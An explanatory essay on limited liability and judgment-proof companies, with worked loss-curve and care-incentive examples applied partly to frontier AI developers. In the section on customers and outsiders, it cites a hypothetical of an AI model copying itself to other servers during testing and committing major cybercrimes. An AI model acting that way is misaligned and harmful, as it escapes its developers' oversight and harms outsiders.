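# Limited liability and the losses a company's risk curve leaves out

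## How a company's loss curve stops at insolvency

Limited liability is the rule that a company's shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's remaining debts. Nearly every large business operates under it. When a company causes more harm than it can pay for, it becomes insolvent, its shares lose their value, and the people it harmed go without part of their compensation. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) built one of the first formal models of this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In his simplest example, an injurer with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000.

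Limited liability also shapes how companies picture their risks. Many plot possible losses on a graph and mark how much risk they accept. They usually measure the losses in their own money, and a company cannot lose more than it has, so the graph ends at insolvency even where the harm to others could be much greater. People disagree about whether this distorts decisions and what would correct it, and the debate now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), written from inside an AI insurance company, treats insolvency as a de facto limit on liability, though one that matters for firms with considerable assets only in large catastrophes.

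### The two curves

A loss exceedance curve gives, for each size of loss, the probability that a year's losses exceed it. With loss size on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical, the curve falls from left to right. Its formula is S(x) = P(L > x), where L is the year's loss. Statisticians call it a survival function. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024), a study of the cost of power cuts, uses the curve per event instead of per year and also calls it a risk curve.

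On a sample loss curve in Hubbard's *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It* (2024), an organisation has about a 40% chance of losing more than $10 million in a year and about a 10% chance of losing more than $200 million, so the chance of a loss between those two figures is about 30%.

Analysts generally build the curve by simulation. As Verisk's *Exceedance probability curve* explains, a catastrophe modeller simulates many years, ranks their losses from largest to smallest, and divides each rank by the number of years to estimate the annual probability of a loss at least that large. In a simulation of 10,000 years, the largest loss has a probability of 0.01% and the next 0.02%. The far right of the curve, which shows the largest losses, therefore depends on a few simulated years and on the modeller's assumptions.

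A risk tolerance curve, drawn on the same graph, gives the highest probability the organisation accepts for each size of loss. In *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation*, Mullins adapts a cybersecurity model by Hubbard and Richard Seiersen. The user of the adapted model compares the tolerance curve with two exceedance curves, one for the risk before any protective measures and one for the risk that remains after them. Wherever the curve for the remaining risk lies above the tolerance curve, the organisation is running more risk than it has agreed to. *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room*, an article from the IT governance association ISACA, lists the usual responses: reducing the risk, transferring it (to an insurer, for example), or avoiding the activity.

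Some organisations set only a few points on their tolerance curve. Karen Clark, who founded the catastrophe-modelling company AIR, reports that most insurers' formal tolerance statements are based on the 100-year and 250-year losses, which have a 1% and a 0.4% chance of being exceeded in a year. Tolerance also depends on what people stand to lose, so different people inside one organisation can draw different curves. Oboni and Oboni, in *Risk Tolerance for Tactical and Strategic Planning*, describe a company whose shipping terminal has a stricter tolerance than its head office, so that several risks are acceptable to the head office but not to the terminal. They regard this as normal, because the whole company can absorb a loss that would cripple the terminal.

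### The cut-off point

Equity is what a company's owners have left after subtracting its debts from its assets, so a company with assets of $50bn and debts of $20bn has equity of $30bn. In *Failures in Risk Management* (Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, 2000), Kimball puts insolvency at the point where losses exceed equity, after which the lenders bear the next part of the loss. Kimball notes that even a firm financed entirely by its owners can fail if its products turn out to be harmful, as asbestos did, and the claims for damages exceed its assets.

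The debt-free company is the easiest case to start from. Call the harm to society L, and call the company's payable assets, what victims could actually collect from it, W. Assume strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused whether or not the defendant was careless, and assume that the courts trace all of the harm to the company. Then

company's loss = the smaller of L and W

losses beyond insolvency = L − W if L is larger than W, and otherwise zero.

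With W of $10bn, a $4bn accident costs the company $4bn, while a $10bn accident and a $10 trillion accident both cost it $10bn. If we plot the company's loss against society's, the line rises one for one until it reaches W, then stays flat. An insurer's loss under a policy with a limit has the same shape. *Coverage Modifications*, a passage from an actuarial textbook, explains that the insurer covers the actual loss up to a fixed amount. Unlike that limit, which the insurer writes into a contract with the customer, W is not negotiated with the victims of an accident.

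The company's exceedance curve differs from that flat line, though the two are easy to confuse. Below W, the company's exceedance curve coincides with society's, because both have the same chance of losing more than any given amount. At W the company's curve drops to zero, because the company cannot lose more than W. The height of the drop is the probability that the harm exceeds W, which is the probability of insolvency. W is the cut-off point, the size of loss at which the company is insolvent and further harm costs its owners nothing.

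A company's exceedance curve leaves out losses beyond the point of insolvency. For example, suppose two hazards each have a 1% annual chance of bankrupting a $10bn company, but one would do $11bn of damage and the other $10 trillion. If the smaller risks are the same, the company's curves for the two hazards are identical.

A tolerance curve drawn in the company's own losses does not limit losses beyond insolvency. Suppose the board of this company resolves to accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of a loss above $100bn. The company satisfies the resolution whatever it does, because it doesn't have $100bn to lose. The resolution would constrain the company only if the board changed the horizontal axis from the company's losses to society's. Engineers already draw such curves. *Risk Analysis Results*, part of the guidance for software that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses on dams and levees,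 plots exceedance probability against the consequences of flooding, without reference to the operator's balance sheet.

### What owners can lose and what victims can collect

If a company has no debt, W is both the most its owners can lose and the most its victims can recover. If it has borrowed, the owners can lose at most their equity, while the most the victims can recover depends on the company's assets and on who gets paid first.

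The table shows how three priority rules would divide $100bn of harm caused by the company with $50bn of assets and $20bn of debt. It leaves out legal costs and the discount on assets sold in a hurry, both of which would reduce what victims collect.

| Order of payment | Owners lose | Lenders lose | Victims collect | Victims left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders first | $30bn | $0 | $30bn | $70bn |
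| Lenders and victims in proportion to their claims | $30bn | $11.7bn | $41.7bn | $58.3bn |
| Victims first | $30bn | $20bn | $50bn | $50bn |

The owners lose $30bn in every row. The order of payment affects only how the remaining $70bn is split between lenders and victims. The victims' share may then fall on their own insurers, or on taxpayers if a government steps in.

The order of claims still matters to the owners because it affects their borrowing costs. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, give the example of an entrepreneur who borrows $300 to buy a taxi licence that keeps its value. The business earns $200, and there is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the lender has first claim, it recovers the licence after an accident and the victim gets $200. The loan is safe, so the lender charges no interest, and the entrepreneur makes $180 on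 average. If the victim has first claim, the victim gets the whole $500 and the lender gets nothing. The lender therefore demands a repayment of about $333 to cover the risk, and the entrepreneur's expected return falls to $150. Giving the lender first claim thus makes the entrepreneur $30 better off on average and reduces the victim's expected compensation by the same amount.

Che and Spier drew the example from New York, where taxi owners in the 1990s had often borrowed so heavily against their licences that little remained for people they injured. One man, left permanently disabled, won $3.2 million from a jury but settled for $132,000. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies holding two or three licences each. W therefore depends on which company a court holds liable, and the wealth of the group behind that company may be out of reach. In *Death of Liability*, LoPucki (1996)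 compares the system to a poker game in which players can lose only the chips they put in the pot, but hardly reduce what they can win by holding chips back.

Equity can also exceed what victims could collect. The market value of a company's shares includes the profits that investors expect in future years. A disaster may wipe out those expected profits, and shareholders then lose value that victims cannot collect. The two limits can therefore differ in either direction, so market value is a poor guide to W.

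Companies nevertheless tend to scale their appetite for risk to equity. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, reports two rules of thumb from consultants who help companies make decisions: set risk tolerance at about one-sixth of the book value of equity, or at about 20% of the company's market value. Risk tolerance here is a single sum of money, roughly the amount r at which the company would be indifferent between refusing and accepting an even chance of gaining r or losing half of r. By the first rule, a company with $30bn of book equity would have a risk tolerance of $5bn. Smith thinks such figures are far too cautious for large companies whose shareholders hold many other investments. But Smith's model, too, counts only the amounts that reach shareholders after everyone else has been paid, so it leaves out harm that the company never pays for.

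### A worked curve

The share of total harm beyond the cut-off point depends on the curve. In an invented example, the annual chance of a loss above x billion dollars is 0.1/x, for losses from $1bn up to a maximum of $10 trillion. Society then has a 10% chance each year of losing more than $1bn, a 1% chance of losing more than $10bn and a 0.1% chance of losing more than $100bn. In the other 90% of years it loses nothing.

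The expected loss, the average over a very long run of years, is the area under the exceedance curve. *Modeling Loss Severity*, an open actuarial textbook from OpenActTexts, derives this standard result through integration by parts. The curve is flat at 0.1 over the first $1bn, which contributes $0.1bn. It then follows 0.1/x from $1bn to $10,000bn, which contributes 0.1 × ln(10,000), or about $0.92bn. Society's expected loss is therefore about $1.02bn a year.

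For the company we measure the same area but stop at W, which gives 0.1 + 0.1 × ln(W).

| Payable assets W | Annual chance of insolvency | Company's expected loss | Company's share of the total | Expected losses beyond insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 1% | $0.33bn | 32% | $0.69bn |
| $100bn | 0.1% | $0.56bn | 55% | $0.46bn |
| $1,000bn | 0.01% | $0.79bn | 77% | $0.23bn |

The $10bn company stays solvent in 99 years out of 100, yet it bears less than a third of the expected harm. The rest comes from the one year in 100 when it becomes insolvent. If its board adopted the tolerance mentioned earlier, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a loss above $100bn, the company would meet it on its own loss curve but exceed it by a factor of ten on society's.

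On this curve, each tenfold band of losses, such as $1bn to $10bn or $10bn to $100bn, adds the same $0.23bn to the expected loss. A larger company bears more of that expected loss, but it has to grow tenfold to take on one more band.

### Why the weight of the tail matters as much as size

The tail is the right-hand end of the curve, and it is heavy when the probability falls slowly as losses grow. Replace 0.1/x with 0.1 divided by the square root of x and leave everything else alone. The chance of losing more than $1bn is still 10%, but the chance of losing more than $100bn rises from 0.1% to 1%, and society's expected loss goes from about $1bn to $19.9bn a year. A light tail, 0.1 divided by the square of x, brings it down to $0.2bn. The company's share moves with it:

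| Payable assets W | Light tail (0.1/x²) | First example (0.1/x) | Heavy tail (0.1/√x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 95% | 32% | 3% |
| $100bn | 99.5% | 55% | 10% |
| $1,000bn | 99.95% | 77% | 31% |

With the light tail, limited liability barely affects even the smallest of these companies. With the heavy tail, a trillion-dollar company bears a slightly smaller share of the harm it might cause than a $10bn company does in the first example. This is because each tenfold band of losses adds more than three times as much to the expected loss as the band before it, so the last band, from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, accounts for about 69% of the total. None of the three companies can pay for any of the losses in that band.

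The assumed maximum loss also has a large effect. If the worst possible loss were $1 trillion, the $10bn company's share would be about 42% in the first example and 9% with the heavy tail. With no maximum, the area under both curves is infinite, and the share of any company, however rich, falls to zero. How much limited liability matters therefore depends largely on how bad the worst cases could be, which can't be determined from a company's accounts.

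Experience is also slow to settle the question. Twenty years without a loss above $10bn would occur about 82% of the time in the first example and 53% of the time with the heavy tail, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence for either. Analysts with plenty of events can do better. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* fits a tail to a utility's records and sets its threshold for a large event at $3.3 million, the 99th percentile of the observed costs, with the caveat that a threshold is usable only if enough large events lie above it. Even with a long record, people can go wrong by assuming the wrong shape for the distribution. Kimball, using monthly returns on large American stocks from 1926 to 1997, counted 16 months of extreme loss where the bell-shaped normal distribution predicted between eight and nine. These results don't establish how heavy the tail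 is for a new technology, but they do suggest that assuming a conveniently light one requires evidence.

### Banks and insurers choose a probability of insolvency

Financial firms are open about the cut-off point. Kimball observes that no firm can hold enough equity to guarantee its solvency, because catastrophic outcomes are always possible. A firm can estimate how much equity would reduce the probability of insolvency to a "socially acceptable small number", which Kimball describes as a compromise among the providers of capital and, for some institutions, their regulators. Freund (2024), an executive at a company that sells cyber-risk products, says in *From Measurement to Management* that organisations often hold capital for losses at the 95th or 99th percentile. Freund's example uses the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded, about $80 million, as the maximum loss and leaves anything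 larger out of the calculation.

A rule of this kind sets the cut-off point but does not limit how much harm lies beyond it. Under a 1% standard, the company in the first worked example needs $10bn, and in the years when it fails the unpaid harm averages $69bn. The company with the heavy tail needs $100bn, and its unpaid harm in a year of failure averages $1.8 trillion. Both have the same probability of insolvency, but the second leaves others with 26 times the expected losses.

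Some actuarial measures pick up this difference. *An Economic Basis for Property-Casualty Insurance Risk-Based Capital Measures* lists four measures in common use. Two of them, the probability of ruin and value-at-risk (the loss at a chosen percentile), depend on whether losses pass a threshold. The expected policyholder deficit also counts how far the insurer's assets fall short of its customers' claims, and tail value-at-risk averages the losses in the worst years. *Solvency Measurement for Property-Liability Risk-Based Capital Applications* shows that the present value of the expected deficit is equivalent to a financial option that policyholders implicitly give the insurer's owners, who may hand over its assets and walk away from the remaining claims. The same calculation, with accident victims in place of policyholders, gives the last column of the first worked table, which is $0.69bn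 a year for the $10bn company. Bystanders to an industrial accident give this option without being asked, whereas policyholders chose their insurer and could have asked about its capital before they paid.

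## The view that limited liability makes companies too careless about disasters

A company that could not pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Economists formalized this argument in the early 1980s. J. S. Summers published *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* in 1983, when Shavell was already drafting his paper on judgment-proof defendants, published in 1986. Summers assumed that injurers are indifferent to risk and cannot buy insurance, while Shavell allowed for risk aversion and insurance. He found that under strict liability, uninsured parties with very few assets take no care, and that above some level of wealth, care rises with their assets.

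The argument soon became the standard view. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, wrote that scholars generally agreed that limited liability encourages excessive risk-taking, and that most accepted this problem because limited liability lets companies raise capital efficiently.

### How much care a company will pay for

Let x be the company's yearly spending on care and p(x) the annual chance of an accident at that level of spending. L is again the harm and W the company's payable assets. Society bears the cost of the care and all of the harm, so it wants the company to choose the x that minimises

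x + p(x) × L.

The company pays for all of its care but for the harm only up to W. It therefore chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x) × (the smaller of L and W).

To see where each would stop, consider one more dollar of care. It lowers the chance of an accident by a small amount, −p′(x), which is the slope of p at that point with its minus sign removed. The expected saving to society is that amount multiplied by L. More care is worth buying as long as the saving is greater than the dollar it costs, so society would stop where

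−p′(x) = 1/L.

If W is smaller than L, the company saves only W when it avoids an accident, and it stops where

−p′(x) = 1/W.

*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) derives the company's condition in this form. A sensible company buys its most effective precautions first, so each further dollar prevents less harm than the one before. Because 1/W is larger than 1/L, the company stops spending while another dollar of care would still prevent more than a dollar of expected harm.

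L does not appear in the company's condition, so a company with $10 billion would take the same precautions against a $20 billion accident as against a $20 trillion one, if both were equally likely and equally expensive to prevent.

### A $2,000bn accident

Suppose an accident would cost $2,000bn and has a 1% annual chance if the company takes no care. Each $1bn a year spent on care divides that chance by e, or about 2.72, so spending x billion dollars a year leaves an annual chance of p(x) = 0.01e^(−x). This curve falls at a rate equal to p(x) itself, so a company that could pay for the accident in full stops adding care when the chance reaches 1/2,000, or 0.05%. Cutting the chance from 1% to 0.05% divides it by 20, which costs ln(20), or about $3.0bn a year.

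A company with W of $200bn stops spending when the remaining chance of disaster is 1/200, or 0.5%. It only has to halve the original chance, which costs ln(2), or about $0.69bn. A company with W of $100bn spends nothing, because its stopping point is 1%, where it started.

| Payable assets W | Spending on care | Remaining annual chance | Yearly cost to the company | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
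| $2,000bn or more | $3.0bn | 0.05% | $4.0bn | $4.0bn |
| $1,000bn | $2.3bn | 0.1% | $3.3bn | $4.3bn |
| $200bn | $0.69bn | 0.5% | $1.7bn | $10.7bn |
| $100bn | $0 | 1% | $1.0bn | $20bn |
| $10bn | $0 | 1% | $0.1bn | $20bn |

The last two columns show the cost of care plus the expected harm, with harm counted only up to W for the company and in full for society. When the company has between $100bn and $2,000bn at stake, the remaining risk is inversely proportional to that amount, so a company with a tenth as much to lose leaves ten times the risk.

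The cost to society rises much less evenly. A company that could pay for half of the accident costs society only $0.3bn a year more than one that could pay for all of it, while one that could pay for only a twentieth costs $16bn a year more. Companies with up to $100bn spend nothing on care, so one that grew from $10bn to $100bn would be no more careful.

The exact proportion depends on each $1bn spent on care dividing the risk by the same number. If the chance were instead 0.01/(1 + x), so that returns to care diminished faster, the company with $200bn would leave a chance of about 0.7% and the company able to pay in full about 0.2%. The poorer company would still take less care, but a tenfold difference in assets would produce only about a threefold difference in risk.

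Real accidents also vary in size, as on the earlier loss curves. Suppose that care lowers every point on a curve by the same proportion, that each $1bn spent on care again divides the risk by the same number, and that some care is worth buying for both the company and society. If the tail is light, the $10bn company would then leave about 5% more risk than society wants. It would leave about three times as much risk as society wants with the curve 0.1/x, and about 37 times as much with the heavy tail.

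### Ventures that should not go ahead

A company also has to decide whether to take on a dangerous activity at all. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage, because it can't be made to pay more than its assets are worth.

The same thing happens in the $2,000bn example. A company with $100bn treats the accident as a cost of $1bn a year, and will start any venture that earns more than that. Society's cost is $4bn a year even if the company takes the right amount of care. Society therefore loses from a venture earning $2bn a year at every level of care, yet the company profits from it. A venture earning $10bn a year would be worthwhile with $3bn of care but does more harm than good without it, and this company will not pay for the care.

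Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that too much capital flows into hazardous industries. The effect on the size of each company is less clear, because a larger company has more assets for victims to collect. A small taxi company that buys another cab exposes the new cab to claims from its existing ones, and may prefer to stay small. Hansmann and Kraakman expect the opposite where a company has a small chance of causing harm far beyond its value, as in the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Such a company may grow too large if the chance of an accident rises faster than output, since almost all of the added harm would fall on others.

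### Liability for negligence

The calculations so far assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less care than the law requires, and Shavell finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under this rule. Suppose the courts require the $3.0bn of care that is best for society. Under strict liability, a company with $800bn would spend $2.1bn on care and expect to pay $1.0bn a year in damages, a total of $3.1bn. Under the negligence rule, it can spend $3.0bn and owe nothing, so it complies. In this example, every company with more than about $740bn complies, even though paying for the accident would take $2,000bn. The company with $200bn still finds it cheaper to be negligent.

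Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this advantage depends on how courts treat causation. A careless company may escape damages by proving that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. With that defence, the $800bn company no longer expects to pay for the 0.05% annual chance of an accident that would remain under proper care, which saves it $0.4bn a year. Being negligent now costs it $2.7bn, less than the $3.0bn cost of complying, so it goes back to spending $2.1bn.

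### Shares as an option

Financial economists reach a similar conclusion by reasoning about call options. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price. If the thing becomes worth more than that price, the holder buys it and keeps the difference. Otherwise, the holder does nothing and loses only what the option cost.

Robert Merton applied option pricing to company debt in *On the pricing of corporate debt* (1973), as did Fischer Black and Myron Scholes. In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe shareholders in an indebted company as having the right to buy it back from its lenders by repaying the debt. The shareholders repay the debt and keep the rest if the assets are worth more than the debt, and hand over the company if they are worth less.

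An option becomes more valuable as the range of possible outcomes widens, because its holder gains from the better outcomes and does not pay for the worse ones. Shareholders may therefore prefer a riskier project even when it is worth less overall. In an invented example, a company owes $80bn and must choose between two projects that cost the same:

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
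| Value of the company's assets afterwards | $100bn for certain | $150bn or $30bn, equally likely |
| Average value | $100bn | $90bn |
| Shareholders' average share | $20bn | $35bn |
| Lenders' average share | $80bn | $55bn |

On average, the risky project destroys $10bn of value, but the shareholders gain $15bn because the lenders lose $25bn. Jensen and Meckling compare an owner in this position to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a very small stake.

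### Why lenders can charge for the risk and victims cannot

Lenders know that shareholders have this incentive. Jensen and Meckling point out that nobody will lend $100 million to a company whose owner has put in only $10,000. In the example above, lenders who expect the company to choose the risky project will lend only $55bn in return for a promise to repay $80bn (leaving interest aside). The owners then have the $55bn they borrowed and shares worth $35bn, or $90bn in total. If they could have convinced the lenders that they would choose the safe project, they would have had $100bn.

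The owners thus bear the $10bn loss themselves, which gives them a reason to limit their own freedom of action. They can accept loan conditions that restrict dividends or further borrowing, or pay an outside auditor to check their accounts. Jensen and Meckling doubt that such conditions can ever be complete, since the lenders would have to write rules for nearly every decision the managers make. Even so, they expect lenders who foresee the problem to charge for it.

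Lenders have also become better at measuring their exposure. In an interview with Mitchell (2004), published as *Model Mind*, Merton explained that a risky loan is equivalent to a safe loan minus a guarantee. The lender supplies money and also promises to absorb the shortfall if the company's assets are worth too little to repay the loan. KMV, a firm that advised banks on risky debt, used Merton's approach to value these guarantees, and the rating agency Moody's bought the firm for more than $200 million.

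People who might be harmed by an accident give a company the same kind of guarantee but receive nothing for it. Suppose a debt-free company worth $100bn can start a venture that would raise its value to $110bn but brings a 1% chance of the $2,000bn accident, which no precaution can reduce. The shareholders' stake would be worth $108.9bn on average (99% of $110bn), a gain of $8.9bn. The expected harm is $20bn, and the victims would recover only $1.1bn of it on average, leaving them $18.9bn worse off. Society would therefore lose $10bn. If the victims could demand $18.9bn in advance, as a lender would, the company would drop the venture.

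People whom a venture could harm cannot bargain with the company as a lender can, because the company can start the venture without their agreement, and most of them may not know that it exists or that they are at risk. A lender who dislikes the terms can refuse to lend, but the neighbours of a chemical plant have no equivalent choice. If the harm could reach millions of people, no one could bargain on behalf of them all.

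Customers are in between, since they can refuse to buy a product they think is dangerous. Trout therefore expects liability to matter less for accidents that harm customers than for those that harm outsiders. His example of harm to outsiders is an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing, before its developer has released it, and commits several major cybercrimes.

Even customers, who have a contract with the company, can protect themselves only if they understand the danger. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) applies Shavell's argument to young companies that sell AI-generated legal advice. Such a company can serve thousands of people at little cost, and one systematic error could harm them all, causing losses far greater than the company's assets. Users often turn to it because they cannot afford a lawyer, and they are poorly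 placed to judge how often its advice is wrong. Many providers also disclaim liability in their terms of service.

Secured borrowing can leave victims even worse off. Hansmann and Kraakman note that, under American bankruptcy law, accident victims rank behind lenders with security over the company's assets, and victims share what remains with the company's general creditors. For a given amount of capital, a company that raises more of it as secured debt has less to lose to victims. A lender with first claim may also have no reason to charge for the risk of an accident, as in the earlier taxi example.

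### Companies close to insolvency

Shareholders have the strongest incentive to gamble when they have almost nothing left to lose. Suppose the assets of the company that owes $80bn fall to $70bn. If it carries on safely until the debt is due, the lenders get $70bn and the shareholders get nothing. A gamble with a 10% chance of raising the assets to $120bn and a 90% chance of reducing them to $20bn would leave the company with only $30bn on average. But it gives the shareholders a 10% chance of $40bn, worth $4bn on average, while the lenders' average share falls from $70bn to $26bn.

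By then the lenders have already made the loan and can't raise its price, so they depend on the conditions they wrote into it. Accident victims have no such conditions to enforce. If the gamble is to rush a dangerous product to market or close a safety department, the harm to the victims can be many times what the lenders lose.

The model of care leads to the same conclusion once a company has borrowed on fixed terms, because its owners then consider only the equity they could lose. In the $2,000bn example, owners of a company with $200bn of assets and no debt would want to spend $0.69bn a year on care. If the same company had debts of $150bn, they would have $50bn at stake and would prefer to spend nothing. A run of ordinary business losses could have the same effect, even if the company's work were no more dangerous than before.

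Hansmann and Kraakman had this concern about the takeovers of the 1980s, which turned many public companies into private ones with heavy debts, little equity and great pressure to produce cash. They add that owners can take their money out before the claims arrive. American states commonly let claimants pursue shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, up to the amount the shareholders received from its assets, but some products and industrial processes cause illnesses that appear only much later.

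### The assumptions behind the argument

The calculations treat the company's owners as rational people who compare small changes in probability correctly and care only about average outcomes. Shavell's main result does not depend on the last condition, since he finds that people who dislike risk also take no care at very low wealth and then more as wealth rises. Mistakes about risk matter more. Trout lists optimism and overconfidence among the biases that can distort care, and these would add to the effect of limited liability.

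The owners must also know the probabilities. A company that could pay the whole $2,000bn, but believed the chance of disaster without care was 0.1% when it was really 1%, would spend $0.69bn and leave a 0.5% chance of disaster, just as the company with $200bn does when it knows the true figure. Underestimating a risk by a factor of ten has the same effect as having a tenth of the money at stake, and overestimating it by the same factor would cancel the effect of limited liability for the $200bn company. Errors of this size are hard to rule out for a kind of accident that has never happened, and they could easily matter more than differences in wealth.

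Finally, the basic model assumes that courts always hold the company liable and award damages equal to the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan study what happens when they do not. In the basic model, a company that can pay in full but escapes liability nine times out of ten behaves like one that is always held liable but can pay only a tenth of the harm. The two problems compound each other. A company with $200bn and an even chance of escaping liability would act as if it had $100bn at stake, and would spend nothing on care. Companies can escape liability because the deadline for suing has passed, because no one can trace the harm to them, or because a claim would cost more to bring than it would recover. A legal cap on damages works like a shortage of assets, even for a rich company. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped liability for an onshore facility at $350 million.

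The basic model also assumes that care makes accidents less likely but no less severe, and that spending on care does not reduce the assets victims could collect. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that changing either assumption can change the result, and that in some cases companies take too much care. Trout cites field studies of environmental damage as strong evidence for the judgment-proof effect. These studies test whether companies behave as the basic model predicts.

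## The view that owners and executives already have enough to lose

Defenders of limited liability argue that the rule is justified despite its drawbacks, because large companies could hardly raise money from the public without it. They can add that the model of care includes only what victims could collect, although a company's owners and managers would lose much more in a disaster.

### Why investors want the limit

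Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, make the economic case for limited liability by considering what investors would do without it. Someone with $1,000 in each of fifty companies could lose their house because of any one of them. Spreading money across companies, which normally reduces risk, would increase it. Investors would therefore hold shares in few companies and spend more time checking on the managers. They would also have to check on each other, since creditors would pursue the richest shareholders first.

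Shares would be harder to trade as well. A rich buyer would have more to lose than a poor one and would offer less for the same share, so there would be no single market price. Takeovers, which help remove bad managers, would become riskier for the buyer. Managers would turn down worthwhile ventures because one failure could ruin their investors.

These benefits are largest in companies with many outside shareholders. Owners who run the business themselves have little monitoring to save on. Easterbrook and Fischel note that almost every case in which a court made shareholders pay a company's debts involved an owner-run company.

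They also treat the survival of the rule as evidence for it. Lenders to small companies commonly ask the owners for personal guarantees, so lenders to large companies could do the same if it were worthwhile. But lenders' bargains do not show that the rule suits accident victims, who cannot bargain.

Easterbrook and Fischel accept that the risk to victims is "a real cost of limited liability", but expect managers to reduce it. Bankruptcy would damage a manager's only career, whereas a shareholder can invest in many companies. Managers therefore want the company to insure for more than its own capital, and the insurer charges for the risk as a lender would. This defence is weakest for the largest disasters. Easterbrook and Fischel concede that insurers exclude very large losses, and a company facing enormous claims may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra for the risk of bankruptcy and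 keep little capital.

### The value of staying in business

Insolvency also costs the owners the profits they expected in later years. Trout points out that the basic model ignores this loss. In the $2,000bn example, a debt-free company with payable assets of $200bn spent $0.69bn a year on care and left a 0.5% annual chance of disaster. Suppose its shares are worth $600bn because investors expect large profits, and a disaster would make the shares worthless. The owners would then want to spend $1.8bn a year, which would reduce the annual chance of disaster to about 0.17%. The yearly cost to society would fall from $10.7bn to $5.1bn, still above the minimum of $4.0bn.

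This incentive weakens as the business loses value. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) found that American companies approaching bankruptcy increased their releases of water pollutants above permitted limits by 50%.

Owners can also lose a valuable business to competitors. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017), in which a company can fail because of an accident or because of poor profits. When accidents are the main threat, the company may take more care than society wants. When poor profits are the main threat, it takes even less care than the basic model predicts, because spending on care makes that kind of failure more likely.

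Suppose delaying a product for more testing would lower the annual chance of a ruinous accident from 0.5% to 0.4%, but raise the chance of losing the whole market to a rival by half a percentage point. The owners would lose the same business in either event, so the delay makes them worse off. If the business were worth three times as much, their expected loss from the delay would also triple. A high share price therefore encourages care only if care does not put the company's market position at greater risk.

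Trout thinks many AI startups are in this position, since they must grow quickly to keep their investors. He doubts the heads of leading developers would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20bn in cash against an accident, and concludes that a shortage of assets is not the main distortion in the industry. He still thinks developers take too little care, but he blames competition and overconfidence instead. He chose $20bn because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover, and his conclusion may not hold for harm a hundred times as large.

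### Reputation

A company can lose customers after an accident that it could easily pay for. If a $1bn accident drives away business worth $5bn, the owners lose $6bn, so they have a reason to take more care than the damages alone would justify. Damage to reputation makes small and medium accidents more expensive for the owners, and it may mean that a smaller accident is enough to make them lose everything. Beyond that point, further harm still costs them nothing.

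Customers also have to notice carelessness before they can punish it. Trout reports that reputation often makes up for poor information about a product's safety, though less well when there are more competitors. People may judge a whole industry by its worst member. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, other American operators realised that they were "hostages of each other". When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging evidence about both began to emerge, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle.

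The operators also set up a body to inspect each other's plants, but only after the accident. Trout considers it unusually effective, partly because a federal regulator could still withdraw a licence. Before the accident, each operator could save money on safety while relying on the others' reputations. Trout expects AI developers to face the same temptation, because one company's disaster could turn the public against them all.

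### Precautions against accidents of every size

A company might still protect the public from disasters while trying to avoid ordinary accidents. Careful testing, for example, might prevent both small and large failures. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, model such a precaution. In their model, the company weighs the cost of the precaution against the average harm, counting the harm from each accident only up to the value of the company's assets.

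The worked loss curves show how much this helps. Under the assumptions used earlier for the $10bn company, the remaining risk is inversely proportional to the expected loss a company bears. A company with W of $1,000bn bears 77% of the expected harm on the first curve, so it leaves about 1.3 times the risk society would choose. On the heavy-tailed curve it bears 31% and leaves about 3.2 times the risk society would choose. The last column shows a precaution that works only against a $10 trillion accident.

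| Payable assets W | All accidents, first curve | All accidents, heavy tail | Only a $10 trillion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 3.1 times the ideal risk | 37 times | 1,000 times |
| $100bn | 1.8 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| $1,000bn | 1.3 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

Reputation strengthens this argument. Suppose every accident costs the owners of the $1,000bn company three times the harm it does, in damages and lost business, until they have lost the full $1,000bn. On the first curve, they would then want enough care to reduce the remaining risk to half the level society would choose. On the heavy-tailed curve, the remaining risk would still be about 1.9 times that level. For a precaution that works only against the $10 trillion accident, it would stay at ten times that level, because the accident would cost the owners the full $1,000bn even without the lost business.

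Much therefore depends on whether precautions against ordinary failures also work against disasters. Trout gives the example of AI models that present invented claims as fact. These errors put customers off, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce them. He sees no comparable reward for research into rare catastrophes, and doubts that developers will do enough of it.

### Whether care makes accidents rarer or smaller

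Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a company at risk of bankruptcy may even take too much care. Victims cannot later collect the money it spends on care, so they in effect pay for part of the precaution.

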